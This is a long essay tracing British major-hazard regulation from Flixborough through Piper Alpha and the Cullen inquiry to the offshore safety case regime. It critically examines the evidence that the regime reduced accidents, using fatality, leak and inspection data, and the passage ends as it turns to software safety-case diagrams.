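On 27 June 1974 Michael Foot, the new employment secretary, announced the court of inquiry and a separate committee of experts on large plants. The court limited itself to the causes of the explosion and its immediate lessons, and left wider policy to the committee. The committee's terms of reference covered the siting, design, operation and modification of hazardous installations other than nuclear sites. The committee became the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards and published reports in 1976, 1979 and 1984.

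Its first report proposed a strategy of identification, prevention and control, and mitigation. As Wilkinson explains it, operators first had to recognise that their sites could cause a major accident and notify the authorities. They then had to assess the risks of their processes and take suitable precautions. Because an accident might still happen, planners would keep housing away from dangerous sites, operators and authorities would prepare emergency plans, and people living nearby would learn what to do.

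In early 1972, before Flixborough, the government had already given local planners a list of dangerous substances, with the quantities above which they should consult the Factory Inspectorate before permitting development. The list could help planners find a dangerous site, but it did not require the operator to work out how an accident might happen there.

The government meant to put the strategy into regulations. In July 1976, however, a chemical plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, released a toxic cloud, and the European Community began work on its own law. It adopted the Seveso Directive in 1982. Wilkinson says that the emerging British ideas significantly influenced the Directive, and its requirement for a safety report owed much to a British committee. Britain implemented the Directive, including that requirement, through the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations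 1984.

Wilkinson traces these regulations directly to the principles of the Robens report. The connection is clear for the idea that those who create a risk should control it. But the special treatment of major hazards owes as much to the Robens committee's argument for stricter state control. The 1984 regulations were milder than what the committee had argued for, since they required a report rather than a licence.

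### What a safety report had to contain

Under the 1984 regulations, manufacturers had to prepare a written report that covered:

- the dangerous substances and the installation
- the system for managing the site
- the potential for major accidents
- the measures to prevent accidents, control them and limit their effects

Wilkinson calls this approach new and radical because manufacturers had to examine their sites and assess the risks themselves. He cites some early evidence that writing the reports was useful. While preparing them under later regulations, some operators found they could keep smaller stocks of hazardous substances, and did so before HSE had examined the reports.

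HSE could challenge a report, compare it with what inspectors found on the site, and use its general powers to stop dangerous work. But apparently a site could operate without HSE having accepted its report. If so, a chemical manufacturer with a weak report could carry on unless HSE intervened, whereas an offshore operator today has to wait for acceptance. A shortage of staff at the regulator would therefore delay the offshore operator, but might let the manufacturer carry on indefinitely.

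The government amended the regulations in 1987, after the Bhopal disaster in India, and again in 1988, after a warehouse fire in Switzerland. It replaced them in 1999 with regulations that applied to the Buncefield fuel depot when it exploded in 2005. A schedule to the 1999 regulations, *Purpose and Contents of Safety Reports*, explicitly requires the operator to use the report to demonstrate that it has put a policy for preventing major accidents into effect, identified the hazards and taken the necessary measures. The current version is the *Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015*.

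By the end of 1984, less than four years before Piper Alpha, HSE was enforcing the general duties of the 1974 Act, overseeing safety reports for chemical sites and licensing nuclear power stations. Wilkinson writes that the offshore oil industry "had been insulated" from the development of safety cases. Lord Cullen could still draw on the 1984 regulations when he later considered what to recommend for the industry.

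## Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry, 1988–1995

The offshore industry stayed apart from these developments because it had its own laws and its own regulator. In the early 1960s the government learned that there might be gas under the North Sea and wanted to profit from it quickly. According to Paterson, it extended the 1930s licensing system for onshore oil and gas to the sea. A clause in each licence obliged the company to follow the minister's instructions on safety, and the minister told companies to follow a code of practice from the Institute of Petroleum. The code had no legal force, and if a company ignored it, the minister could only revoke the whole licence. He had no power over the industry's many contractors, who were not parties to the licence.

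### From the Sea Gem to detailed regulations

In December 1965 BP's drilling rig Sea Gem sank and 13 men died. The inquiry had no formal powers, because no statute covered safety on the rig. It recommended a statutory code with "credible sanctions", similar to American law, but also warned that the industry was so large and complex that generalisations could be "both inapt and dangerous". Paterson notices the tension between the recommendation and the warning, since a detailed code for every rig is made up of generalisations.

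Parliament passed the Mineral Workings (Offshore Installations) Act in 1971. The Act put a manager in charge of each installation, with powers like those of a ship's master (Barrell, 1992, *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*). It left the details to regulations, which ministers could change more quickly than an Act to keep up with new technology.

The regulations came slowly, in eleven sets between 1972 and 1980. The first to deal with the substance of health and safety appeared in 1976, more than a decade after the Sea Gem sank, and the regulator later admitted preparing it "hurriedly". Rules on fire-fighting equipment followed in 1978. The last set, in 1980, covered well control, the prevention of uncontrolled flows of oil and gas from a well. By then several of the largest fields were in production, including Piper, which had started in 1976.

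The standard account begins with the failure of prescriptive rules. The full set of these rules for offshore installations had existed for only eight years when Piper Alpha burned.

### A regulator with two jobs

The Robens committee was criticising detailed safety rules on land just as the government began writing them for the North Sea. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 put general duties ahead of detailed rules, but it hardly changed practice offshore. In 1977 the government extended the 1974 Act's general duties to offshore employers but kept the detailed regulations made under an Act of 1971. It left enforcement of both to the Department of Energy's Petroleum Engineering Division, which inspected installations for the Health and Safety Executive under an agency agreement. Paterson calls the arrangement untidy at best and incoherent at worst.

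The same division was also responsible for licensing oil exploration and production. Paterson draws here on *The Other Price of Britain's Oil* (1982) by the criminologist W. G. Carson, which traced how responsibility for offshore safety moved between departments but always stayed with the officials who issued the licences. Carson also described how hard the energy officials fought to keep that responsibility.

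The government had a chance to separate the two jobs after a blowout on Norway's Ekofisk Bravo platform in 1977. It set up a committee under J. H. Burgoyne, which reported in 1980. The committee saw the problems of running two inconsistent systems, but the majority favoured keeping both, with the energy department in charge. Two members, Lyons and Miller, dissented, warning of the "possibility of shared values and membership of closed groups" between the regulator and the industry.

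Carson and the dissenters diagnose the problem differently from the standard account. If they were right, a department that wanted oil produced was badly placed to slow production for safety, whether the law consisted of detailed rules or broad goals. The remedy would be an independent regulator with enough inspectors, which rewriting the rules alone would not provide.

### The night of 6 July 1988

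Piper Alpha produced oil and gas, and pipelines connected it to other platforms. Two pumps, A and B, moved condensate, a light flammable liquid that comes up with natural gas. On 6 July the crew had shut down pump A for an overhaul, and the day shift had removed its pressure relief valve for maintenance. According to Engineers Ireland's *Piper Alpha what have we learned*, the crew had almost certainly closed the open pipe with a metal plate called a blind flange, but nobody had tested it for leaks.

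A permit to work is a form that authorises a maintenance job and should warn others that equipment is out of use. On Piper Alpha, one permit covered the overhaul of pump A and another covered the valve. At about 9.45 p.m. pump B stopped, and the night shift could not restart it. The operators would have known that pump A was out of service, but its overhaul had not started and its fault was not serious, so it was reasonable to consider using it. They did not know that the valve was missing. When they tried to start pump A, condensate escaped and exploded.

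This account is a reconstruction. According to the Loss Prevention Bulletin, little physical evidence remained and none of the platform's senior managers survived. The inquiry could conclusively rule out only a few of the other possible causes. The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* puts the likely first leak at about 30 kg, far less than what burned later.

The explosion disabled much of the emergency equipment, including the fire controls. The fire pumps did not start automatically because the crew had switched them to manual. Even with water, the deluge system, which should have sprayed the equipment, might have worked badly. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that some of the spray heads had clogged. Cullen called the clogging a long-standing problem, and the operator, Occidental, had not yet replaced the pipework.

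Meanwhile two connected platforms, Claymore and Tartan, kept pumping oil and gas, which fed the fire. After about twenty minutes, according to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, the fire burst the riser of the gas pipeline from Tartan, the section that rises from the seabed to the platform. The other pipelines then ruptured one by one, and the flames rose about 200 metres. The Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Process Safety* attributes the scale of the disaster mainly to the large quantity of gas in three high-pressure pipelines.

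Many of the crew gathered in the accommodation block to wait for rescue. Smoke blocked the way to the lifeboats, and neither helicopters nor ships could evacuate the men. Cullen found that the platform manager took "no initiative in an attempt to save life". Most of those who escaped climbed down knotted ropes or jumped into the sea.

Of the 226 people on board, 61 survived. Two men from a rescue craft also died, bringing the death toll to 167. At least 109 of the dead had inhaled smoke, while 11 died of burns and other injuries. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* records that searchers later recovered 81 bodies from the accommodation block. Many of these men survived the first explosion but died because they had no safe place to wait and no way off the platform.

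### What the inquiry found

The government appointed Lord Cullen a week after the fire. His inquiry sat for 180 days between November 1988 and February 1990, according to The National Archives' *Piper Alpha Public Inquiry*. The energy secretary published the two-volume report on 12 November 1990 (Hansard, 1990).

Cullen criticised Occidental for preparing poorly for a major emergency. The company lacked some necessary safety arrangements, and its staff often ignored others, including the permit system. In a speech thirty years after the fire, he said Occidental had not systematically identified and assessed the platform's hazards. The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned* quotes him calling this "a dangerously superficial approach".

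Cullen was just as severe about the regulator, calling its inspections of Piper Alpha "superficial to the point of being of little use as a test of safety". Energy department inspectors had visited the platform in June 1987 and June 1988, the second time only weeks before the fire. Their reports contrasted sharply with what witnesses told the inquiry.

Cullen also criticized the rules themselves. He thought detailed rules encouraged companies to check their compliance instead of assessing the risks of their own platforms, and that such rules dealt poorly with hazards that arise when several components interact.

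The events of 6 July give some support to both diagnoses. Better inspection might have found the clogged spray heads, and it did not require a goal-setting law, since detailed regulations on fire-fighting equipment had existed for ten years. But someone had to study the platform and its connections as a whole to see what would happen if a fire on Piper Alpha reached a pipeline full of gas from Tartan, and an inspector checking one item of equipment at a time might not have asked that question.

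### What Cullen recommended

Cullen made 106 recommendations. The first called for the operator of every installation to submit a safety case to the regulator. As Paterson summarises it, the operator would have to demonstrate that:

- its safety management system was adequate for the design and operation of the installation
- it used safe equipment
- it had identified the potential major hazards and taken measures to prevent them or limit their effects
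- people would have a temporary safe refuge in a major emergency, and a way to evacuate, escape and be rescued

A safety management system is the organisation and procedures a company uses to control its risks. On Piper Alpha it would have included the permits and the handover between shifts. The operator would also carry out a "formal safety assessment", with numerical estimates of risk where necessary. Cullen insisted that the operator, not the regulator, remained responsible for managing day-to-day safety.

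Cullen recommended moving offshore safety from the Department of Energy to HSE. In a Commons debate the following month (Hansard, 1990), one MP recalled that the Burgoyne majority had taken the opposite view, and that Cullen had decided only "on balance". His recommendation addressed the conflict of interest that Carson and the dissenters had complained about. The standard account emphasises the form of the rules and leaves out this recommendation.

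New regulations would replace four existing sets, on construction, fire-fighting, life-saving equipment and emergency procedures. Their main provisions would set goals, with non-binding guidance on how to meet them. Cullen agreed with a witness from the oil company Conoco who believed that safety could not be legislated, and Paterson cites this to show how far Cullen broke with the past. But the witness also said there had to be enough legislation to maintain minimum standards.

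Barrell, who headed HSE's new Offshore Safety Division, considered the recommendations on workforce involvement among the most important in Cullen's report. He said Cullen believed that high standards depended on the informed commitment of everyone working offshore. The government immediately accepted all 106 recommendations.

### The onshore and Norwegian precedents

In Chapter 17 of his report, Cullen examines the 1984 regulations for hazardous sites on land and the similar requirements that operators already faced in Norwegian waters. Wilkinson says Cullen "carefully considered and endorsed" an existing concept.

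In his lecture *The Development of Safety Legislation*, Cullen (1996) called the onshore safety report "the model" for this type of control. Pape (1992), writing for HSE, said the offshore safety case "builds on, but goes beyond" the onshore report.

The main change was formal acceptance, which the onshore rules did not require. Cullen wanted to make it a condition of operating lawfully offshore because of the particular hazards there. Barrell added that workers on isolated platforms were exceptionally vulnerable and needed the extra assurance.

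During the consultation on the new regulations, critics complained that requiring safety cases to be accepted went further than the onshore rules. Barrell replied that an onshore report only had to give certain information, while an offshore safety case had to demonstrate that its safety arrangements were adequate. He thought it would be inconsistent to demand a demonstration and then not say whether it had succeeded.

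The simpler story was already spreading by September 1991, when Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) said that the industry had once relied on "rigid regulations" and that operators now had to identify their own hazards. The new law did not exist until the following year, so HSE had not yet accepted any cases under it. Until 2018, readers who wanted to check the story against Cullen's report had to pay £70 for a printed copy, according to Energy Voice (2018).

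### The 1992 Regulations

HSE's Offshore Safety Division took over in April 1991. It began with a core staff of about 100 and had 226 a year later, including 108 inspectors. The target was 400 by 1994. The government promised to raise annual funding for the work from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95.

The reform therefore changed the form of the law and the regulator's independence and resources at about the same time. If offshore safety improved afterwards, the timing alone cannot show which of these changes caused the improvement.

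The Offshore Safety Act 1992 brought the older offshore rules under the Health and Safety at Work Act so that ministers could replace them with goal-setting regulations. Ministers made the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations in November 1992, and the regulations took effect on 31 May 1993. As under today's regulations, the safety case had to show that the operator had identified and controlled its major accident hazards. The case also had to show that the operator's management system was adequate to ensure compliance with safety law, and that the operator had adequate arrangements for auditing it.

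A new installation could not operate until HSE had accepted its case. An existing installation could keep operating without an accepted case until 30 November 1995 if its operator had submitted a case. This gave HSE time to discuss the defects in a case and ask for a revision.

After HSE accepted a safety case, the operator had to revise it as necessary, obtain HSE's agreement to any change that made it "materially different", and resubmit the whole case every three years. Failing to follow the procedures in an accepted case was a crime. Cullen described the result as "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions".

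Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* reported that all but one of 215 safety cases arrived on time, and the exception, from Norway, was a day late. By 30 November 1995, HSE had accepted 225 cases for existing installations and refused none.

HSE refused none of the safety cases, which could mean that it was reluctant to close any platform. *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996) gives HSE's explanation. Baily, who had worked on the assessments, says HSE accepted many of the cases only once operators had committed to major improvements, sometimes following considerable discussion. Operators could not finish all the improvements before the deadline, so an accepted case did not always mean that a platform had already reduced its risks as far as the law required. Inspectors still had to check that operators made the improvements they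 had promised.

The prospect of the regulations led some operators to make expensive changes. Wilkinson describes one that reconsidered where its crew lived and built a new accommodation block on a separate structure, connected to the main platforms by a 70-metre bridge. The operator chose the bridge's length by calculating what would happen if a riser on the main complex failed. On Piper Alpha, men had died in an accommodation block next to a riser fire.

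### Specific rules that remained

Neither Cullen nor HSE wanted to abolish all specific requirements. In his 1996 lecture, Cullen said that some regulations prescribing detailed measures were still needed. He distinguished between rules that set out how a company must work out its precautions, for example by requiring a risk assessment, and rules that specify the precautions themselves. His main concern was that there were too many rules of the second kind. He also conceded that under specific rules companies know what to do, and inspectors can more easily detect and prosecute breaches.

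The best example is the emergency shutdown valve, which closes to keep the oil or gas in a pipeline from feeding a fire on the platform. In 1989, while the inquiry was still sitting, ministers made regulations that required these valves and governed their location. Cullen calls this a strict duty, meaning that an operator must comply in all circumstances and cannot argue that a valve would cost too much. The rule directly addressed the main source of fuel for the Piper Alpha fire and was in force years before the first offshore safety cases.

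The temporary refuge requirement combined the two styles. Operators had to provide a refuge, but they could choose a design to suit the installation. During the consultation, some respondents called HSE's draft guidance too prescriptive and too closely modelled on large platforms. Barrell agreed that a small or normally unmanned installation might need something different. But he rejected the suggestion that every standard should be negotiable, and cited Cullen's view that tough standards would be one of the main pressures for improvement.

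The older detailed regulations also remained in force when the first safety cases were due. Ministers replaced the main ones from 1995 onwards. The fire and explosion regulations of 1995, for instance, required operators to take "appropriate measures" to protect people and to secure an effective emergency response. The last replacements, on design and construction, followed in June 1996. Paterson finds some prescription even in these later regulations, but considers them goal-setting on the significant issues.

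Baily reports that carrying out Cullen's recommendations cost the industry an estimated £2.3–2.6 billion, about 80% of it for hardware improvements. Complying with the Safety Case Regulations accounted for £1.2–1.4 billion of the total.

### The argument about labour

In *Paying for the Piper* (1996), a study of labour relations in the offshore industry, Charles Woolfson, John Foster and Matthias Beck argue that the reform sidelined labour. Offshore workers had gained the right to elect safety representatives in 1989, but unions did not gain the right to appoint them, a right they had held on land since 1977. The criticism is especially relevant to safety cases because, when an operator assesses its own risks, its workers are best placed to contradict it, and they may keep quiet if they fear for their jobs.

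In *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea*, published in The Independent in July 1993, a University of Glasgow professor wrote that in the years before the fire the oil companies had run the industry "virtually on their own terms". The article nevertheless called Cullen's report a turning point.

Barrell's 1992 paper contains the government's side of the argument. He said operators would consult the workforce on key parts of the safety case, normally through the platform's safety committee, and should take due account of its views. Parliament had also just passed the Offshore Safety (Protection against Victimisation) Act 1992, on Cullen's recommendation. The Act made it unfair to dismiss offshore workers for acting as safety representatives or safety committee members, and protected them against lesser penalties for doing so.

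These protections addressed part of the criticism, since a representative who lost his job now had a legal claim. They did not give unions a formal role or ensure that workers influenced what the operator wrote. Four years later Baily still listed workforce involvement among the challenges. Project teams on land had generally managed the preparation of the safety cases, with extensive help from consultants who left once HSE accepted the cases. Offshore workers often found it hard to relate the cases to their daily jobs. Inspectors had already used their legal powers to enforce a commitment in one safety case to pass on essential information about controlling hazards.

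## Evidence on whether the offshore regime reduced major accidents, 1993–2026

The last claim in the standard account is that major accidents fell after the reform. No accident on a British offshore installation has killed anything like 167 people since 1988, and supporters of the regime treat that record as evidence that safety cases work. Wilkinson, a supporter, accepts that the ultimate test is whether major accidents become less frequent, but thinks they are so rare that historians may have to make the final judgement. Until then, people rely on substitute measures such as deaths of all kinds, oil and gas leaks, inspectors' findings and opinions within the industry.

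### Deaths and the 90% figure

HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022) records four deaths offshore between 2012 and 2021. One worker fell from a height, one died during routine lifeboat maintenance, one drowned or suffocated, and something collapsed and trapped the fourth. The report's injury rates imply about 290,000 worker-years over the decade, so the death rate was about 1.4 per 100,000 workers a year. An earlier HSE report recorded eight deaths in the ten years to 2014/15, according to Oil & Gas Advancement.

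This rate has little to do with major accidents. At four deaths a decade, it would take more than 400 years to reach the 167 deaths on Piper Alpha. Better ladders and harnesses could halve the deaths from everyday accidents without changing the chance of another such disaster. The count also leaves out helicopter flights to and from installations, which the Civil Aviation Authority regulates. A crash on the way to a platform could kill as many people as the loss of the Sea Gem did and not appear in HSE's figures.

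The offshore fatality rate is said to have fallen by 90% between 1988 and 2018, but the origin of this figure is unclear. HSE's 2021 report cannot be the source, because its series starts in 2012. HSE recorded no deaths in 2018, so a direct comparison with 1988 gives a fall of 100%. Whoever calculated the 90% figure must have averaged several years, counted other kinds of death or defined the rate differently.

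Any such percentage depends mostly on starting from 1988. If the workforce stayed the same size, a year with 16 deaths would be a 90% improvement on a year with 167, but 16 is four times the number HSE counted in the decade to 2021. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary year in the 1980s had six deaths and an ordinary year in the 2010s had three, a fall of 50%. Adding Piper Alpha's 167 deaths to the first year makes the fall 98%, although the improvement in ordinary years is still 50%.

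### The gap since Piper Alpha

A fairer comparison is between the rates of disasters over long periods before and after 1988. Britain had two disasters on offshore installations between 1965 and 1988, the Sea Gem (13 deaths) and Piper Alpha (167 deaths). That is 0.087 a year, or 2.87 expected over the next 33 years, up to 2021. If disasters occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of having none in that period is e^−2.87, or about 6%. On this calculation, luck is a fairly poor explanation for the absence of disasters in those years.

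The result depends on including the Sea Gem. That rig sank before Parliament had passed any law on offshore safety, so its loss is not evidence against the detailed regulations that came later. With Piper Alpha alone, the expected number of major accidents is 1.43 and the chance of none is 24%. If the earlier period starts in 1972, the year of the first detailed regulations, the figures are 2.06 and 13%.

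All these calculations treat the earlier rate as known, although it is estimated from one or two disasters. Another test takes the number of disasters as fixed and considers only their timing. If two disasters fall at random within 56 years, the chance that both fall in the first 23 is (23/56)², or 17%. For a single disaster, the chance is 23/56, or 41%. Statisticians would not normally take either figure as good evidence that the rate changed.

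The record looks better after adjusting for the industry's growth. Britain had few rigs in the 1960s, but Oil & Gas Advancement reported about 332 installations in 2014/15. If the average year after 1988 had three times as many installations as the average year before it, the later 33 years would count as 99, the 17% would fall to 3.6%, and the 41% would fall to 19%. The number of people at risk has dropped, however, from about 33,700 full-time workers in 2014/15 to about 22,000 in 2021. A good measure of exposure would need to account for both installations and workers, since an accident on a platform with no crew cannot kill many people.

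The dates are also a problem, because people chose them after seeing the record. The earlier period begins with one disaster and ends with another, which makes its rate look high. In June 1988 an official at the Department of Energy could have credited the existing rules with 22 years without a disaster on this scale. Almost five of the quiet years since the second disaster had passed before the Safety Case Regulations took effect in May 1993, so safety cases cannot explain the whole quiet period.

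### What operators changed

Wilkinson's examples of expensive modifications are better evidence for the regime than the accident count. One operator moved its living quarters 70 metres away because it expected the regulations. Another found a fault in its relief pipework while writing its safety case and spent £6 million on the pipework. Both changes would matter in the kind of fire that destroyed Piper Alpha. But a supporter of safety cases chose these examples, and they don't show how often writing a safety case revealed such faults.

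The Health and Safety Commission tried to measure the regime's general effect in an interim evaluation in 1995. Baily reported in Oil & Gas Journal that the Commission used a sample of figures from operating companies to estimate that the regime had cut average individual risk, the calculated chance that a particular worker will die in a year, by about 70%.

Such an estimate comes from models of how a platform might fail, not from accident counts. The companies that supplied the figures also had to persuade HSE that they had reduced their risks as far as was reasonably practicable, so they had a reason to report large reductions. Wilkinson says operators sometimes stretched such models beyond what the data could support. For example, engineers may have plenty of data on ordinary valves, but it is unclear how well those data apply to the very large, individually made shutdown valves on platforms.

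More than 70% of the workers surveyed for the evaluation felt more confident about their safety now that every installation needed an accepted safety case. Managers said they understood their risks better, but they worried about the paperwork and about how much to trust the calculations. Wilkinson attributes what is apparently the same study to Aberdeen University, and quotes its conclusion that the regulations had a "positive impact on safety". A follow-up in 1999 was also positive overall.

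These opinions are some evidence, especially when they come from workers who would be harmed by a bad safety case. The 2013 survey in which 76% of respondents preferred goal-setting is weaker evidence, because the consultancy that ran it, GL Noble Denton, was also helping governments write goal-setting laws, according to Offshore Engineer's *Progress after Piper*.

### Leaks of oil and gas

Fires like the one on Piper Alpha start with a leak, and leaks are frequent enough to track over time. HSE's *Offshore statistics* lists a dataset of leaks that goes back to 1992. HSE also records how much equipment is in use, so engineers can estimate how often each type leaks. But the data begin four years after Piper Alpha, in the year ministers made the Safety Case Regulations, so they can show whether leaks became rarer under the regime but can't be used to compare it with the years before.

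The table gives HSE's figures for 2012–2021. RIDDOR, the British rules on reporting injuries and dangerous occurrences, covers leaks that caused a fire or explosion, needed action to prevent one, or could have killed or seriously injured someone. Since 2015 the totals have also included leaks that operators report only because of a European directive, such as many spills of diesel and lubricating oil.

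| Year | All releases | Reportable under RIDDOR | Classed as major |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 105 | 105 | 8 |
| 2013 | 118 | 118 | 6 |
| 2014 | 94 | 94 | 3 |
| 2015 | 93 | 93 | 3 |
| 2016 | 100 | 61 | 2 |
| 2017 | 108 | 67 | 1 |
| 2018 | 100 | 57 | 6 |
| 2019 | 128 | 61 | 3 |
| 2020 | 94 | 63 | 0 |
| 2021 (provisional) | 91 | 63 | 1 |

The number of releases reportable under RIDDOR almost halved between 2013 and 2016 and has changed little since. HSE's quarterly figures, which it has not validated, continue the series. *Quarterly HCR Stats 2024 Q4* (2025) implies 62 such releases in 2023, and *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2025* (2026) implies 62 in 2024 and 56 in 2025. Operators began using a new reporting form in 2015, just before the largest drop, so part of the drop may come from a change in how they recorded leaks.

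In 2018 HSE warned the industry about "stagnating safety performance", according to HSE's *Process safety leadership findings of Energy Division inspection programme* (2025).

The overall totals can overstate or understate progress. They fell from 92 releases in 2024 to 67 in 2025, but releases reportable only under the European arrangements accounted for 19 of that drop of 25. HSE also divides the number of releases by production, and this rate was the same in 2012 and 2021, at 67 releases for every million barrels of oil equivalent produced per day. However, the 2021 rate appears to use the wider total of 91. With only the 63 releases reportable under RIDDOR, it would be about 46.

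Major releases have become rare. Offshore Energies UK, the industry body, says in *Health & Safety Insight 2025* (2025) that 2024 was the fifth year in a row without one. HSE's provisional figure for 2021 includes one, so the two sources conflict unless HSE later reclassified that release. There were none in 2025 either. In February 2026, about 500 kg of hydraulic oil escaped on Piper B, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha, and HSE's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2026* (2026) lists the release as major.

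The severity classes do not depend only on the weight of the release. In 2025 a release of 6,890 kg of gas on the Golden Eagle platform counted as minor, while one of 0.05 kg on Magnus counted as significant. At least ten gas releases that year were larger than 30 kg, the likely size of the first leak on Piper Alpha. Whether a leak becomes a disaster depends on whether the gas ignites and whether the shutdown valves, fire pumps and refuges then work, and a count of leaks does not measure the condition of that equipment.

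### Key Programme 3 and later inspections

HSE inspected the equipment from 2004 to 2007 in a project called Key Programme 3. Many platforms had reached or passed the end of their design life, and large companies were selling them to smaller, less experienced ones. The programme covered nearly 100 installations run by 33 companies, according to Drilling Contractor's *3 year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity*. Offshore Technology puts that at about 40% of the platforms in British waters.

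HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3* describes how teams of three, usually two specialists from different fields and a regulatory inspector, worked through standard questions onshore and offshore. They scored each topic red for a major failing, amber for an isolated failure or incomplete system, green if it complied, and white if they had not tested it or had no evidence.

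The inspectors judged the plant to be in poor physical condition at more than half the installations. SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009) adds that they found backlogs of 26,000 hours of non-routine maintenance. Steve Walker of HSE's offshore division told Offshore Technology that some installations were good, but the variation between companies and even within them worried him.

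*Lessons from the North Sea*, by the American law professor Steinzor (2011), cites a more alarming result. The ventilation systems of temporary refuges failed to some degree in 64% of inspectors' tests. These refuges must keep out smoke and gas while the crew waits inside. Cullen had recommended them after a fire in which most of the dead had inhaled smoke.

Every operator had to have an accepted safety case that dealt with the refuge, so acceptance did not guarantee that the ventilation would close. The inspectors also found that many operators had vague equipment standards, with no maximum closing time for a valve or limit on how much it could leak. One company used the same standard on all its installations even though the equipment differed. Others relied too much on new risk assessments to justify running with degraded plant. These findings fit Wilkinson's earlier observation that some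 safety cases made poor installations look better than they were.

But Key Programme 3 is also an example of the regime in operation. The same regulator that had accepted the safety cases went offshore, tested the equipment and published embarrassing results. *UK's HSE criticizes North Sea energy structure* (Izundu, 2007) reported that the regulator also warned companies they could face closure or prosecution. By 2009 the industry had made good progress, according to SHP, though HSE wanted more. Nobody carried out a comparable survey before 1988, so the 2007 results do not show whether the plant was in better or worse condition than under the old rules.

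Later inspections still found many problems. In 2020 inspectors rated about a third of the topics they examined as poor or worse, and in 2021 about a quarter. Astutis, a training firm, citing HSE's 2024 statistics, puts the share at 30% in a year with no deaths. HSE inspects more hazardous installations and weaker operators more often, so these scores do not describe the average platform. The number of breaches also depends on how often inspectors visit. They found 1,152 breaches in 141 inspections in 2017 and 752 in 114 inspections in 2021, a fall from about eight per inspection to about seven.

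### Other explanations

If major accidents did become less likely after 1988, safety cases are only one possible cause. Most of the money spent on Cullen's recommendations went to hardware, and the 1989 rule on emergency shutdown valves shows that the law could require hardware without a safety case. Safety cases deserve credit for equipment that operators bought after finding a danger in their own analysis, but not for equipment they would have had to install anyway. The larger, independent inspectorate could also have improved safety under the old rules. The companies had just seen an operator lose a platform and most of the people on it, so they had reason to spend more on safety whatever the law required.

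Ageing platforms make the record harder to interpret. Corroded pipes and worn valves increase the danger, so the regime may have prevented accidents even if the accident rate stayed level. But as fields run down, companies employ fewer people offshore and eventually close platforms, so fewer people are at risk.

Small leaks and minor injuries may be under-reported, since HSE usually learns of them from the operators. Poor reporting by British factories in the 1960s gives some reason for suspicion. Nobody could hide an accident on the scale of Piper Alpha, so the most reliable data cover events too rare for statistics. Data on more common events depend on honest and consistent reporting, and a company that starts taking safety more seriously may even report more leaks.

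Researchers also cannot compare similar British platforms with and without an accepted safety case, because every existing installation faced the same 1995 deadline for having one.

### Norway and the American debate

Norway seems an obvious comparison, since its companies also work in the North Sea. It adopted goal-setting regulation after the loss of the Alexander L. Kielland platform in 1980, and it requires operators to show, before they begin an activity, how they will manage the risks. Its regulator combines incidents such as fires, gas leaks and well control problems into a single weighted index. According to the National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), the regulator estimated from this index that the risk of a major accident had fallen by about 50% in the previous decade.

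That decade began about twenty years after Norway's reform, so introducing the reform cannot by itself explain the fall. The improvement also did not continue on every measure. Norway's regulator, now called Havtil, recorded 34 near-misses with the potential to become major accidents in 2025, excluding helicopter incidents, and says the number has been stable since 2013. Norway's system is also so similar to Britain's that its record cannot show what would have happened under detailed rules.

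The United States relied more on detailed rules, and after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010 Americans argued about whether to adopt the British safety case system. Steinzor opposed adopting it, and asked why BP, one of the largest operators in the North Sea, had not brought better habits to the Gulf of Mexico if safety cases changed a company's culture. BP's experience in Britain is some evidence against that claim. It is weaker evidence against safety cases as a form of control, because no regulator was enforcing one in the Gulf.

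Steinzor also compared injuries among drilling crews, using figures that companies volunteered to a trade association. In 2009, crews worked about 33 million hours in American waters and about the same in European waters. Crews in American waters had more injuries that needed medical treatment (72 against 48) but fewer that led to time off work (32 against 48). Steinzor acknowledges that nobody audited the figures and that everyday injuries are a poor guide to major accidents. The figures do not show that either system was better at preventing blowouts, and the European ones cover other countries as well as Britain.

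Her criticism of British risk limits is less convincing. She says the system allows a risk of death of one in 1,000 per worker per year, but the HSE guidance she quotes gives that as the maximum tolerable risk, and operators below it must still reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. She also says the system requires companies to spend no more than about $1.5 million to save a life, but she notes that HSE generally multiplies the value of a life by six when deciding how much a company should spend.

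Her point about secrecy is stronger. Outsiders cannot read British offshore safety cases, so academics and campaigners cannot check whether the arguments are good or whether operators keep their promises. The National Academies committee could not examine any case that HSE had approved either, and had to use one written for a decommissioned rig in another North Sea country.

The committee said it did not intend to rate the British, Norwegian and American regimes. Officials, company representatives and union officials from the North Sea told it they believed the new approach had reduced the risk of major accidents, but admitted that this was hard to measure. The committee also questioned the usual description of the British and Norwegian systems as goal-setting, because in its view the law in both countries mainly requires companies to follow a process of analysing and managing risk. An accident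 does not in itself breach that requirement, though it may lead the regulator to investigate whether the company followed the process properly.

The committee saw the clearest difference in how regulators enforce the rules. American law requires at least one inspection a year of each of more than 2,000 offshore installations. In 2016 about 120 inspectors did this, often on short visits, and issued 2,400 notices for breaches. HSE had about 125 offshore staff for some 320 installations. In 2015 it carried out 135 planned inspections, which might each last two or three days. It found more than 750 breaches but issued only 35 formal notices. It usually worked with the operator to fix the problem, and charged operators for its time.

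Steinzor doubted that the United States would pay for this level of attention. When she wrote, the American regulator had about 55 inspectors for 3,500 facilities in the Gulf, and she thought a safety case regime would need many times that number.

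## Argument diagrams from software and defence engineering since the 1990s

The offshore record is evidence about laws, inspectors and equipment. The argument diagrams that people also call safety cases came instead from engineers who, from the late 1970s, were working out how to trust the computers that protect reactors and run military equipment. Testing alone could not show that the software would almost never fail.

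### Why testing was not enough

The methods that worked for valves and pumps did not work for software. Engineers can measure how quickly a valve wears out, and two valves rarely fail at the same moment, but a programming error is present from the start and in every copy of the program.

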